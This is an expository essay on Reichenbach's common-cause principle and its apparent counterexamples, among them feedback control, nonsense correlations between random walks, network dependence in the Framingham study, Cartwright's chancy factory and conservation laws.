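A car's cruise control measures the speed and adjusts the throttle to keep it constant. Hills and wind affect the speed, the speed affects the throttle, and the throttle affects the speed. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this general kind. In terms of the car, with everything measured from its normal value,

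- speed = throttle + outside push
- rate of change of throttle = −100 × speed

The outside push varied smoothly and at random. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

| | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside push and speed | Yes | 0.043 |
| Speed and throttle | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Outside push and throttle | No | −0.999 |

The throttle responds to the outside push from hills and wind only through the speed, yet it is almost uncorrelated with the speed and almost perfectly correlated with the push. This happens because the controller keeps changing the throttle until the speed is back to normal, and by then the throttle's force must be equal and opposite to the push.

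The speed is proportional to the throttle's rate of change, with the sign reversed. Any quantity that stays within limits is uncorrelated with its own rate of change in the long run, because it must rise through each level about as often as it falls through it. Speed and throttle are therefore uncorrelated, apart from chance.

The equations imply a small positive correlation here, equal to the speed's standard deviation divided by the push's. In this simulation the push varied 23.2 times as much as the speed, which gives the observed 0.043. Kennaway instead treats that value as indistinguishable from zero, since chance alone could produce a value up to about 0.05 in a run of this length. A better controller would bring the correlation closer to zero but would not eliminate it.

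In a graph without loops, correlation weakens along a single trek, so two near-zero links could not produce a correlation of −0.999. If we draw a separate copy of each variable for each moment in time, the throttle's position is the sum of all its past adjustments. Each adjustment is only weakly related to the present push, but their sum matches it almost perfectly, just as many weak common parents can produce a strong correlation.

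This case is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, because the outside push does cause the throttle's movements, but it violates faithfulness. Other violations of faithfulness tend to depend on exact weights, but this one persists when the controller's settings change, because a controller's function is to keep one variable steady. Discovery methods such as the PC algorithm would delete the real links between push, speed and throttle. The problem also arises outside engineering, since animals regulate their temperature by feedback.

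Experiments can also mislead. Kennaway imagines a candle placed near a room's thermostat. The furnace reduces its output and the rest of the room gets colder, so someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a way that the furnace detects candles. But if a variable barely changes when we change something that should affect it, we have reason to look for a controller.

### A row of spins

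In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a **spin** that points up or down and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Suppose the spins form a long row with no external magnetic field. Two neighbours have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. At temperature T, the probabilities of agreement and disagreement are in the ratio e^(J/kT) to e^(−J/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The correlation between neighbours, the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, is tanh(J/kT).

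Whether one pair of neighbours agrees is independent of whether any other pair does. The correlation between spins r places apart is therefore the product of r equal factors:

tanh(J/kT)^r.

If the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each step along the row, neighbouring spins agree 95% of the time. The correlation is 0.35 between spins ten places apart and 0.005 between spins fifty places apart. Cooling the row brings the factor closer to 1, so the correlation extends further. In two or three dimensions, many routes connect any two spins, and below a critical temperature the correlation does not fall to zero, however far apart the spins are.

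The row of spins has the same correlations as a chain of arrows with weights of 0.9, and any spin between two others screens them off from each other. But neighbouring spins act on each other equally, so there is no physical reason to point an arrow one way rather than the other. The middle spin is also not an earlier common cause, because it has its value at the same moment as the other two.

Four spins in a square are even harder to represent with arrows. Each pair of opposite corners is independent given the other pair, but no loop-free arrangement of arrows along the sides implies both independences. Any such arrangement makes at least one corner a collider. Holding that corner fixed would normally correlate its two neighbours, which are opposite corners and should be independent given the other pair.

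Copies in time solve this problem too. A standard simulation repeatedly picks a spin and resets it at random, with probabilities that depend on its neighbours. With a factor of 0.9, a spin whose two neighbours both point up is reset to up with probability 0.997. If its neighbours disagree, up and down are equally likely. The row eventually reaches the correlations given by the formula from any starting arrangement, even though each spin responds only to its neighbours.

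### Flocks, humidity and magnets

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who wrote the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, treats systems like these as counterexamples to common-cause principles. One of his examples is a flock of birds that turns as a unit. If all the others follow one bird, that leader is an ordinary common cause. But there might be no leader, and each bird might respond to nearby predators and insects while staying close to its neighbours, as though springs joined them. In that case, he argues, the birds' movements are correlated without any local common cause.

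In another example, aeroplanes take longer to take off on the same days that washing takes longer to dry in a nearby town, and humidity seems to be the common cause. But this explanation assumes that the humidity at the airport is correlated with the humidity in the town. Neither directly causes the other, and Arntzenius says that no earlier quantity in any one place determines both. The two are similar because the air is close to equilibrium.

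His remaining example is a material whose spins line up as it cools. The cooling aligns the spins but does not determine which way they point, so it does not screen them off from each other. The direction depends on the microscopic details of almost the whole material and its surroundings.

A defender of the principle can reply that the common causes are earlier states of the neighbours. Suppose each bird in a row sets its heading according to its own heading and those of the birds on either side a moment earlier, with some independent randomness. Even if the headings start out independent, birds up to two places apart share a cause after one moment, and birds up to twenty places apart share one after ten. If the causal graph has a separate variable for each bird's heading at each moment, it has no loops and the causal Markov condition holds. The same reply works for humidity if we follow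 the air and its moisture backwards in time.

I think this reply is right about where the correlations come from. But the shared causes of two distant birds' headings lie some way in the past, and holding one of them fixed leaves many others that can still correlate the birds. To screen the birds off from each other with common causes, we generally have to hold fixed a great many earlier headings, or the state of the whole flock at one moment. If each of 300 birds can only turn left or right, the flock has about 10⁹⁰ possible states. The same state would practically never recur, so nobody could check from records whether two birds are independent given that state.

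Arntzenius similarly objects that the principle becomes trivial if any scattered collection of microscopic facts can count as a common cause. The principle is useful because we can usually find a fairly simple, localised cause, but here we can't.

However, the causal Markov condition also implies a prediction that is easier to test. In the model, a bird's heading should be independent of a distant bird's heading at the same moment, given only the headings of the first bird and its two neighbours a moment before. With two possible headings per bird, these three earlier headings give eight cases to check instead of 10⁹⁰. They need not be causes of the distant bird's movement, so they may screen off the correlation without being its common cause. The observations must also be close enough together in time, because more birds can influence the first one over a longer interval.

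Arntzenius recommends treating a flock or a magnet as a single system and not demanding a common cause for correlations among its parts. People usually think of a rigid object this way, since its two ends move together. But he also suggests that strong correlation among the parts is what makes something a single system. On that definition, one could excuse any correlation that lacks a common cause by calling the correlated things one system. The exemption is more convincing if there is separate evidence that the parts interact, such as a bird changing course after its neighbour does.

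## Trends and linked observations

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle in which nothing seems to connect the two correlated quantities. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with higher water also tend to have more expensive bread. In a passage quoted in San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, Sober attributes both increases to "endogenous reasons", meaning that each quantity rises for its own reasons.

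In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices, and the principle of the common cause* (2001), Sober claims that any two causally independent quantities will be correlated if both keep rising, even if only on average. The argument does not depend on the example of bread prices and sea levels, for which a historian might still suspect a remote common cause, such as industrial growth.

### How two trends correlate

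Suppose the records of bread prices and water levels both cover 200 years and rise steadily. Both are then above their midpoints for the last 100 years. Each is high half the time, and they are high together half the time, whereas if they were independent they would be high together a quarter of the time. The covariance is 0.25, the largest that two events can have.

Real records also fluctuate around their trends. If a quantity rises evenly by a total of R, the trend has a variance of R²/12. Suppose both records fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1. If each rises by 4 in total, their correlation is about 1.33 / 2.33 = 0.57, and if each rises by 10, it is about 0.89. A longer record contains a larger total rise, so collecting more years of data brings the correlation closer to 1.

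The date plays the same mathematical role here as a common cause. Within any one year, a bread price above its trend does not make a water level above its trend more likely, so the date screens off bread prices from water levels. But the date only indicates how far each process has gone and does not cause bread prices to rise.

### How many observations a record contains

Records without a trend can mislead too, if each value depends on the one before. Suppose X and Y are two records of n observations each, independent of each other and standardised. The covariance calculated from them is the average of n products. It is zero on average, but its variance is

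(1/n²) × the sum, over all i and j, of r_X(i, j) × r_Y(i, j),

where r_X(i, j) is the correlation between the i-th and j-th observations of X, and r_Y(i, j) is the same for Y. If the observations within each record are independent, only the n terms with i = j remain, and the variance is 1/n. If nearby observations resemble each other in both records, many more terms are positive and the variance is larger. Resemblance in only one record does no harm, because the other factor in each extra term is zero.

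Suppose each record carries over a fraction φ of its deviation from one year to the next, and the rest of each year's value is new. Observations k years apart then have a correlation of φ^k, and n years are worth about n(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) independent ones. For 1,000 years, this gives:

| Fraction carried over | Equivalent independent years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 10 |

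In a **random walk**, each value is the full previous value plus an independent random step, so each step affects every later value. The formula does not hold here because the variance keeps growing.

### Yule's nonsense correlations

The statistician Udny Yule (1926) compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014) gives their correlation as 0.95. Yule thought most people would agree that the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense" (quoted in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, 2016). He attributed such results to the yearly figures not being what he called random series, and his experiments with random walks also produced large correlations.

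Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, proved how widely these correlations spread for the **Wiener process**, the continuous version of a random walk. The correlation coefficient of two independent Wiener processes averages zero, but its standard deviation is nearly 0.5. For n independent pairs of observations, the standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), so about five pairs would produce the same spread. In their simulations of 10,000-step walks, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Correlating the walks' separate steps instead of their positions would give a standard deviation of only 0.01.

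The length of the record does not matter because a long random walk looks like a short one drawn on a different scale, and a correlation coefficient does not depend on scale. Ernst, Rogers and Zhou use this property in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*. They also calculated higher moments of the coefficient, which gave the first approximation to its full distribution.

Measured from its own average, a random walk is a sum of waves that complete a half cycle, a whole cycle, one and a half cycles and so on over the length of the record. Their expected variances are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first wave accounts for 61% of the total and the first three for 83%. The walk's overall shape therefore depends mostly on a few random numbers, however many steps it has. Two walks correlate strongly if their slowest waves happen to be large, positively if those waves rise and fall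 together and negatively if they move in opposite directions.

Other measures of correlation do not solve the problem. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) studied Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which use only the order of the values.

| Coefficient | Standard deviation for long independent walks | Standard deviation for 2,000 independent pairs |
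|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.022 |
| Spearman's | 0.47 | 0.022 |
| Kendall's | 0.33 | 0.015 |

With 2,000 observations, the conventional test counts a Spearman coefficient as significant if its absolute value exceeds 0.044. More than nine in ten pairs of independent random walks would pass this test. Xie and Zhu propose a threshold that does not shrink as the number of observations grows, based on the coefficient's distribution for random walks.

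*Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), by the same two authors, examines distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a true value of zero only if two variables are independent. In simulations with 5,000 steps, it averaged 0.50 between the walks and 0.025 between their steps, and 82% of pairs of walks had a value above 0.3.

Zhu and Xie also proved that a common safeguard, the shuffling test, wrongly indicates that unrelated walks are related, with a probability that approaches 1 as the walks get longer. The test repeatedly puts the values of one record in random order and counts how often the shuffled records are as strongly associated as the original ones. They hardly ever are, because shuffling removes the dependence between successive values.

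The trouble is less severe if a series tends to return to its average. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) describes results for independent series of this kind, in which the coefficient's distribution approaches a normal curve centred on zero. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, extended the theory to pairs that may be correlated. The calculated correlation settles on the true one as the record lengthens, but the record can need to be very long, as the last row of the table of equivalent years shows.

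### Replies to Sober

One reply, from Hoover, is that the correlation exists in the sample but not in the probabilities, because successive years are not independent draws. Christopher Hitchcock and Miklós Rédei give the same reply in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

The probability in the reply is taken over the different ways history could have gone, with the year fixed at, for example, 1900. The causal graph has one chain of variables for the bread price in successive years and another for the sea level, with no path between them. The causal Markov condition therefore implies that the bread price and the sea level in 1900 are independent. The records do not contradict this, but they hardly test it, because history has happened only once and gives us one price and one sea level for 1900.

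Reichenbach interpreted probabilities as frequencies, which seems to make the reply harder for him to use, but the covariance still goes to zero if the frequencies are taken over an endless record and both quantities eventually pass any fixed mark and stay above it. The share of years in which either quantity is below its mark then goes to zero, and so does the covariance between the events of each being above its mark. Sober's correlation between such events comes from the finite stretch of history in which the quantities cross their marks.

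Arntzenius suggests a different reply in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which is to apply the principle to the chances of moving from one value to the next. Given earlier bread prices, later bread prices are independent of later sea levels. The data are then evidence about these chances, and the principle does not require a common cause for the correlation in the data.

Suppose that each year the price of bread rises by a penny with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays the same, and that the water level independently rises by a millimetre with the same probability. Over 300 years, the price and the water level have a correlation of almost 1. But both rise in about 36% of years, as independence predicts. We can estimate the chances of these yearly changes from one history because every year provides another transition, whereas we can't estimate the probabilities for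 1900 this way. This makes Arntzenius's version more useful in practice, although it assumes that the chances are stable and that we know which earlier values they depend on.

Hitchcock and Rédei object to their own reply. Reichenbach's actors may stay ill for several days, and an illness can leave them immune, so successive nights are not independent either. Excluding every such case may remove many of the examples that made the principle attractive.

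The example of the actors seems to hold even if each illness lasts several nights. Suppose that illnesses last four nights on average and that each actor is ill on 17% of nights, as before. Each record then carries over about 0.7 of its deviation from one night to the next, so 1,000 nights give about as much information about the correlation as 340 independent ones. If the actors' illnesses were independent of each other, the calculated correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.054. The observed correlation of 0.31 is nearly six times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

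The reply therefore requires that the influence of the past fade quickly compared with the length of the record, not that the observations be independent. This is a matter of degree, and the same two actors' records could fail to meet the requirement if they covered thirty years and both actors fell ill more often as they aged. Part of the correlation would then come from the two trends, as it does with the bread and the water.

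Sober rejects these defences. He accepts that one of them suggests a weaker principle that avoids the original example, but argues that this principle fails too. His argument uses biologists' distinction between **homology**, a similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and **homoplasy**, a similarity that evolved separately. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, also finds problems with attempts to show that Sober's case only appears to conflict with the principle or that it has no practical consequences, and proposes another version of the principle.

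Sober seems right that the principle is false if it covers every correlation in data. His example does not refute it as a claim about probabilities. But people who use the principle usually start from data, so they need to check whether their frequencies estimate any stable probability.

### A recent version of the dispute

The same argument took place on the web forum LessWrong in 2026. The essay *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* claimed that every correlation comes from either coincidence or a causal connection, and that coincidence becomes less likely as the sample grows. Its author asked for counterexamples.

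One commenter gave the example of two independent Wiener processes, whose correlation can easily exceed 0.8 whatever the sample size. The commenter also noted that the Moon's distance from the Earth is slowly increasing while the Andromeda galaxy's distance from the Milky Way is decreasing. The two distances have a large negative correlation but no plausible causal link.

The author responded by limiting the claim to correlations that remain after a correct statistical analysis, but admitted to having no "bulletproof checklist" for one. Another commenter defended the principle using the graph that has a separate variable for each moment. On this view, a correlation over time mixes many of the graph's variables, so it is not a correlation between two of them.

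The revised claim could become circular if "correct" just meant that every remaining correlation had a causal explanation. But we can check each record for trends and slow changes before comparing the two. If both records show them, we have a reason to distrust their correlation that does not depend on what we believe about its cause.

### People who know each other

The variance formula also applies when the observations come from different people rather than different times. Lee and Ogburn (2019) apply the same reasoning to social networks in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*.

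In one artificial example, each person in a study has a number. One coin toss decides whether X rises or falls as the numbers go up, and a separate toss decides the same for Y. X and Y are independent, yet every possible dataset shows a strong association between them, positive if the tosses match and negative if they don't. Recruiting more people does not remove the association, because the data still contain only one pair of tosses.

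Lee and Ogburn distinguish this from **confounding**, in which an unmeasured common cause produces the association. Repeating the whole study with new people exposes this error but not confounding. In the coin example, half of the repetitions would give a positive association and half a negative one, averaging zero. If a common cause raises both X and Y, the repetitions will keep giving a positive association.

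In real networks, there are two main reasons why connected people resemble each other:

- They may share unmeasured characteristics. Relatives share genes, neighbours share surroundings, and people tend to make friends with others like themselves.
- They may pass something on, such as an infection or a habit.

X and Y can appear to be associated if people connected in a network resemble each other in both, even if entirely different characteristics cause the resemblance in each. Lee and Ogburn simulated such pairs with no true association between X and Y, then analysed the data as if the people were independent.

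| Dependence in X and Y | Standard deviation assumed by the analysis | Actual standard deviation of the estimates | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In X only (Y shuffled) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 94.8% |
| Weak in both | 0.031 | 0.038 | 88.6% |
| Moderate in both | 0.031 | 0.055 | 79.2% |
| Strong in both | 0.031 | 0.074 | 71.0% |

The first row shows that dependence in one variable alone is harmless. In the last row, the variance of the estimates is nearly six times what the analysis assumes, which is equivalent to losing about five-sixths of the people. In other simulations with even stronger dependence, most correlations were close to 1 or −1.

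### The Framingham Heart Study

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of one town in Massachusetts since 1948. It has included more than 15,000 people, and more than 3,000 papers in leading medical journals have used its data. Most of these papers treat participants as independent, although they make up nearly a quarter of the town's population and many belong to the same families.

Lee and Ogburn tested this assumption with a statistic called Moran's I. It averages the product of two people's deviations from the mean over all connected pairs, then divides by the variance. To see how large Moran's I would be by chance, they shuffled people's values among the positions in the network. The table gives the results in standard deviations above the value expected by chance. Without dependence, a result above about 1.64 would occur one time in twenty.

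| Published analysis | Outcome | Suspected cause | Part of the outcome left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity and the mass of the heart's left ventricle, men | 2.26 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| The same, women | 2.23 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| Heart-rate variability and death | 3.54 | −0.41 to 1.85 | 1.38 to 2.05 |
| A sibling's obesity and one's own | 7.10 | 15.91 | 2.76 |

The last column matters because standard methods assume that whatever a model leaves unexplained is independent from person to person. The ranges in the third row cover eight measures of heart-rate variability and 24 models.

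The evidence of dependence is strongest for siblings' obesity. That analysis comes from research on whether obesity spreads through social ties, a hypothesis which implies that the participants are not independent. The evidence for heart disease is more mixed. Lee and Ogburn examined five papers on heart disease and related conditions and found moderate evidence in three. The table shows the other two, where dependence was clearest. Among women, body mass index shows no clear dependence, although a spurious association with heart mass would require dependence in both variables.

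Lee and Ogburn's tests show that some of these papers probably overstated the precision of the associations they reported. This does not mean that the published conclusions are wrong. Obesity may well enlarge the heart, and Lee and Ogburn do not claim otherwise.

### Species and nations

Shared ancestry creates the same problem when the observations are species. Suppose an ancestral species happened to have thick fur and short legs, and twenty species descended from it kept both traits. If another twenty species inherited thin fur and long legs from a different ancestor, fur thickness and leg length will be strongly correlated across the forty species. But the correlation may reflect only one coincidence in the ancestors, which their descendants inherited.

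Suppose that two traits evolve as independent random walks in two groups of twenty species, and that 80% of the variance comes from the period before each group split into separate species. The correlation between the traits across all forty species then has a standard deviation of about 0.47, compared with 0.16 for forty unrelated species. Five or six unrelated species would give about the same standard deviation as these forty.

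Correlations between relatives concern a single trait and have ordinary common causes. When two traits are correlated through shared ancestry, each ancestor passes on both, but if evolution started again, their correlation would be as likely to be negative as positive. Geneticists face a version of this problem when they look for genes associated with a disease, because participants may be related without knowing it. Lee and Ogburn describe geneticists' methods of allowing for relatedness as very successful.

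Nations also inherit institutions and languages, and they copy their neighbours. A correlation between two customs across fifty countries may therefore rest on far fewer than fifty independent cases.

### What the remedies can repair

For a random walk, the simplest remedy is **differencing**, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one. This recovers the independent steps, so ordinary tests work again. Differencing also turns a steady trend into a constant, but it does not remove an accelerating trend, because the changes keep growing. Biologists can similarly compare differences between closely related species, since these differences arose after the species separated.

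Differencing can also hide a real common cause. Suppose a slow cause moves as a random walk with yearly steps of standard deviation 1, and two records follow it with independent yearly fluctuations of standard deviation 3. Over 1,000 years, the two records typically have a correlation of about 0.95, but their yearly changes have a correlation of only 0.05, because each change includes just one step of the common cause, which is small compared with the independent fluctuations.

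Differencing also doesn't show which quantity affects which. Economists often use **Granger causality**, which tests whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, points out that a common cause can produce this pattern too. If a poor wheat harvest raises the price of bread in March and of pasta in April, bread prices will help predict pasta prices even though neither affects the other.

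Networks have no obvious equivalent of a yearly change, so researchers have to model how similar every pair of people is. Lee and Ogburn tried a method from genetics that uses a table of these similarities. It largely corrected the errors when they gave it the true table for their simulated networks, but if the table was even slightly wrong, the intervals again contained the true value too rarely. In the real data on obesity and heart mass, they could use only the recorded social ties, and strong signs of dependence remained.

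Their main advice for new studies is to recruit people from many unconnected networks, so that accidental associations in different groups tend to cancel out. Researchers who compare nations or species usually can't do this, because they already have most of the cases that exist.

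## Correlation that remains once the common cause is known

Some effects of a common cause remain correlated even when we know that cause and hold it fixed. Rising bread prices and rising water levels present the opposite difficulty, since they can be correlated even though nothing causes both.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright invented the best-known case. A city buys a chemical for its sewage plant from two factories and wants to know which to sue for pollution. One factory, Cheap-but-Dirty, uses a genuinely random process that yields the chemical on 80% of the days it runs. Whenever the process yields the chemical, it also releases a pollutant.

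On a day when the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant each appear with probability 0.8, and they appear together with probability 0.8. If they were independent, they would appear together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. So even when we know the process is running, they have a covariance of 0.16, although neither causes the other.

Suppose the factory runs on half of all days and nothing else produces either substance. Over all days, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. The formula for a conjunctive fork accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 of this. The other 0.08 comes from the covariance within running days, which contributes 0.5 × 0.16.

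### One chance or two

Tainted food also gives each of Reichenbach's actors a 0.8 probability of falling ill, but both fall ill on only 64% of the nights when the food is bad, because each actor's body responds to the food independently. The factory's two outputs instead both depend on the outcome of a single chance event.

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher who developed Reichenbach's ideas, called this second pattern an **interactive fork**. As Spohn, in *On Reichenbach's Principle of the Common Cause*, explains, it is a conjunctive fork with ">" in place of "=" in the first condition:

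p(A and B | C) > p(A | C) p(B | C).

Salmon weakened the principle to allow a common cause to form either kind of fork. Van Fraassen instead concluded from similar examples that the principle is only "a tactical maxim of scientific inquiry", which a rational person may accept or reject.

Salmon's version allows for the factory, but it has a drawback. One reason for requiring an equals sign, which Spohn attributes to van Fraassen, is that any correlation that remains when C is held fixed still needs an explanation. If ">" is also acceptable, a remaining correlation no longer signals that something may be missing. An earlier event that accounts for a tenth of a correlation could then count as its common cause.

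A more modest reply is to look for an intermediate step. If the process succeeds or fails some time before the substances leave the factory, its success is itself an earlier common cause. Both substances appear if the process succeeds and neither does if it fails, so success screens them off from each other. One can stipulate that no such step exists, but this is a substantial extra assumption, since most chemical processes take time.

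### Is an imaginary factory enough?

The factory, Cheap-but-Dirty, denies causing the pollution. It argues that a common cause should screen off its effects from each other, and that the factory doesn't screen off the chemical from the pollution, so the pollution must come from using the chemical in the sewage plant. Cartwright's point is that anyone who trusts screening off could be fooled by this defence.

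Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, replies that the story seems incoherent. If using the chemical caused the pollution, the factory it came from would not matter, yet the story implies that it does. This is a good objection to the company's excuse, because the city could refute the excuse by checking the days when it bought from the other factory. But the objection does not undermine the example, since a guilty company's excuse doesn't have to be consistent.

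Glymour's more important objection is that the factory is "nowhere". He says one could refute special relativity in the same way, by imagining a body that accelerates past the speed of light. He challenges critics to build a real, feedback-free system that still violates the causal Markov condition once they have taken every cause into account, including their own actions. He predicts they will fail with hammers and nails, batteries and light bulbs, or household chemicals.

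Whether this answers Cartwright depends on what kind of claim the principle is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If it is meant to follow from the concepts of cause and probability, one coherent counterexample refutes it, even if the factory doesn't exist. Cartwright's example seems coherent enough for that. Glymour doubts that anyone knows what the concept of causality contains, and suggests that infants might even be born with an understanding of causes that includes the Markov condition. But that would be a fact about human psychology, and we could still describe the factory without contradiction.

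If the principle is instead an empirical claim about the actual world, Glymour is right to ask for a real example. He also admits that the Markov condition, unlike the speed limit of light, is not part of an exact, well-tested theory. He compares it to the fact that rabbits don't have opposable thumbs. A freak rabbit might have one, but trying to catch rabbits by their thumbs would still be a bad strategy. On this reading, even a real exception would not weaken the principle much unless such exceptions were common.

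Cartwright thinks such cases are common. She concludes that "where causes act probabilistically, screening off is not valid". Hausman and Woodward (2004) cast doubt on her view of how chancy causes behave in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*. The factory shows only that a chancy cause can fail to screen off its effects. The troupe's tainted food is just as chancy, yet it screens off the two illnesses from each other.

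### Causes described too coarsely

Glymour lists several ways to produce a false counterexample, and the simplest is to merge different values of a cause and then forget having done so. Suppose a cause has three equally likely levels, and A and B are independent at each level:

| Level of the cause | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
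| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Middle or high | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

The last row merges the upper two levels. Independence would give A and B a joint probability of 0.49, so a covariance of 0.04 remains. This happens because A and B are both more likely at the high level than at the middle one, and the merged description doesn't specify which level is present.

A and B have a covariance of 0.107 across all three levels. The difference between "low" and "middle or high" accounts for 0.08 of this. The remaining quarter does not violate the principle.

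An interactive fork could produce the same data. A factory that ran two-thirds of the time and, when running, gave each output a probability of 0.7 and the pair a probability of 0.53 would match the last row. We could not tell the two apart with any amount of data on A, B and the merged cause. We would have to measure the cause more finely and see whether the remaining covariance disappeared.

Measuring the common cause with error also leaves some correlation. Suppose two standardised variables depend linearly on a normally distributed common cause, and we measure that cause with an instrument whose readings have a correlation of 0.9 with it and whose errors are independent and normally distributed. Holding the reading fixed leaves 19% of the covariance between the two variables. Researchers who adjust for a rough measure, such as income for a family's circumstances, should therefore expect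 some correlation to remain.

Leaving out one of several common causes can also leave some correlation, as Papineau (1988) notes.

### Do incomplete causes support the principle?

Crowding and the lack of a dining car together screened off the two commuters' journeys from each other, but neither did so alone. *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (Sober and Steel 2013) proves that, in a fairly general setting, if several causes together screen off one event from another, none of them can do so alone.

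The proof relies on the cause being "ordinally invariant", which roughly means that the values of the cause that make one effect more likely also make the other more likely. Without this condition, both the whole cause and a part of it can screen off the effects. For example, we have seen a cause with three values that affects two events without correlating them. If such a cause acts alongside another, the other can still screen off the effects when the first is left out.

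The theorem weakens the argument for the principle from familiar examples. Air pressure seems to screen off the barometer from the storm, and many other familiar causes do the same for their effects, but these causes are rarely complete, so the examples don't show that complete causes always screen off.

Suppose a known cause C screens off A from B exactly, but an unnoticed second cause is present in half of the cases with C and raises the probability of each effect from 0.4 to 0.6. Differences in the second cause contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the covariance of A and B given C. Since that covariance is zero in total, A and B must have an average covariance of −0.01 when we hold both causes fixed. The complete common cause, which consists of C and the second cause together, therefore doesn't screen off A from B, even though C alone does.

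Sober concludes that finding incomplete causes that screen off is not evidence that complete causes must do so. That seems right for exact screening off. But people usually observe that a correlation *nearly* disappears. This is compatible with a complete cause that screens off exactly, if the parts left out make little difference.

### The poisoned goblets

Sometimes the missing part of the cause is too small to see. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Arntzenius imagines that Cleopatra wants to sacrifice about fifty of a hundred slaves. She gives each of the hundred a goblet of wine containing a single molecule of a poison so strong that one molecule kills. The molecules drift in the wine, and each slave then drinks half a goblet.

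About half of the slaves swallow the molecule, and both their hands turn red before they die. Each hand therefore turns red with probability 0.5, and both turn red together with probability 0.5, so the covariance is 0.25. Every slave drinks the same amount from an identical-looking goblet, so no visible earlier event screens off the color of one hand from the color of the other.

The position of the molecule screens off the two hands from each other, so the example is consistent with the principle in general. But it refutes a version restricted to large-scale events. The only large-scale event that screens off the hands is death, which comes afterwards, and if the poison did not always kill, even death would not screen them off. Arntzenius concludes that the principle cannot hold within a class of events if some of their causes lie outside that class. This is awkward for Reichenbach, who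 wanted to base the direction of time on patterns among large-scale events.

A defender of the principle can always reply that part of the cause is still missing, and scientists often reason this way. In hysteresis, for example, a material's response to a force depends on its history as well as its apparent present state. Glymour thinks we ordinarily conclude from this that our description of the present state is incomplete.

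That is sensible when further research could find the missing part, but a serious test of the principle requires a case where we have independent reasons to think nothing is missing.

### When a fixed total splits by chance

Conservation laws provide the best candidates for such correlations. Suppose a 2 kg brick falls on a sharp edge and breaks in two, and nothing beforehand determines where the crack will run. If the left piece weighs 1.2 kg, the right piece must weigh 0.8 kg. If this outcome has probability r, each piece has its stated weight with probability r, and both do with probability r, which is more than the r² expected if the weights were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes examples of this type to Salmon and Gerhard Schurz.

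The brick's weight is a common cause of the weights of the pieces, and holding it fixed can reverse their correlation. Suppose half of all bricks weigh 1 kg and half weigh 3 kg, and each splits 40:60 or 60:40 with equal probability. Heavier bricks break into heavier pieces, so the weights of the left and right pieces have a correlation of 0.67 over all bricks. Among bricks of the same weight, the correlation is −1, because the two pieces' weights add up to a fixed total.

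In van Fraassen's example, a particle decays into two parts. Total momentum is conserved, but the particle's earlier state does not determine either part's momentum. If the particle was at rest, the parts fly off with equal and opposite momentum. Neither part seems to cause the other's motion, since they start moving at the same time and the situation is symmetrical.

Arntzenius generalises the example to any total that stays constant while the quantities that make it up change by chance. Those quantities will be correlated, and no earlier event will screen off the correlation. The principle can hold for quantities with a constant total only if they change deterministically. It is then trivially true, because the earlier state fixes everything and no other information matters.

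The size of these correlations depends on how many parts share the total. Suppose there are n parts with equal variances, and every pair has the same covariance. The total does not vary, so the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances must add up to zero. The correlation between any two parts is therefore −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two parts, about −0.11 for ten, and about −0.000001 for a million. This helps to explain why people who study large systems rarely need to account for the correlations that conservation laws produce, even though energy and momentum are conserved in all of those systems.

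The brick is not a convincing exception in the actual world, because in classical physics the exact state of the brick and the edge determines where the crack runs. "A 2 kg brick falls" is only a coarse description of that cause. According to the encyclopedia, classical physics describes no processes that combine chance with conservation. Quantum mechanics does on some interpretations, and if one of those is right, the decaying particle shows that the principle, taken as an empirical claim, has exceptions. But such cases also involve entanglement, which creates further difficulties.

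### Effects that are not distinct

Some correlations remain because the two "effects" are partly the same thing. Suppose a dart lands at a completely random point on a board. Region B covers half of the board, and region A lies inside B and covers a quarter of the board. The dart lands in both regions with probability 0.25, but if the two events were independent, that probability would be 0.125. The throw causes both events but does not screen them off from each other, and if the process is truly random, no other earlier event does either.

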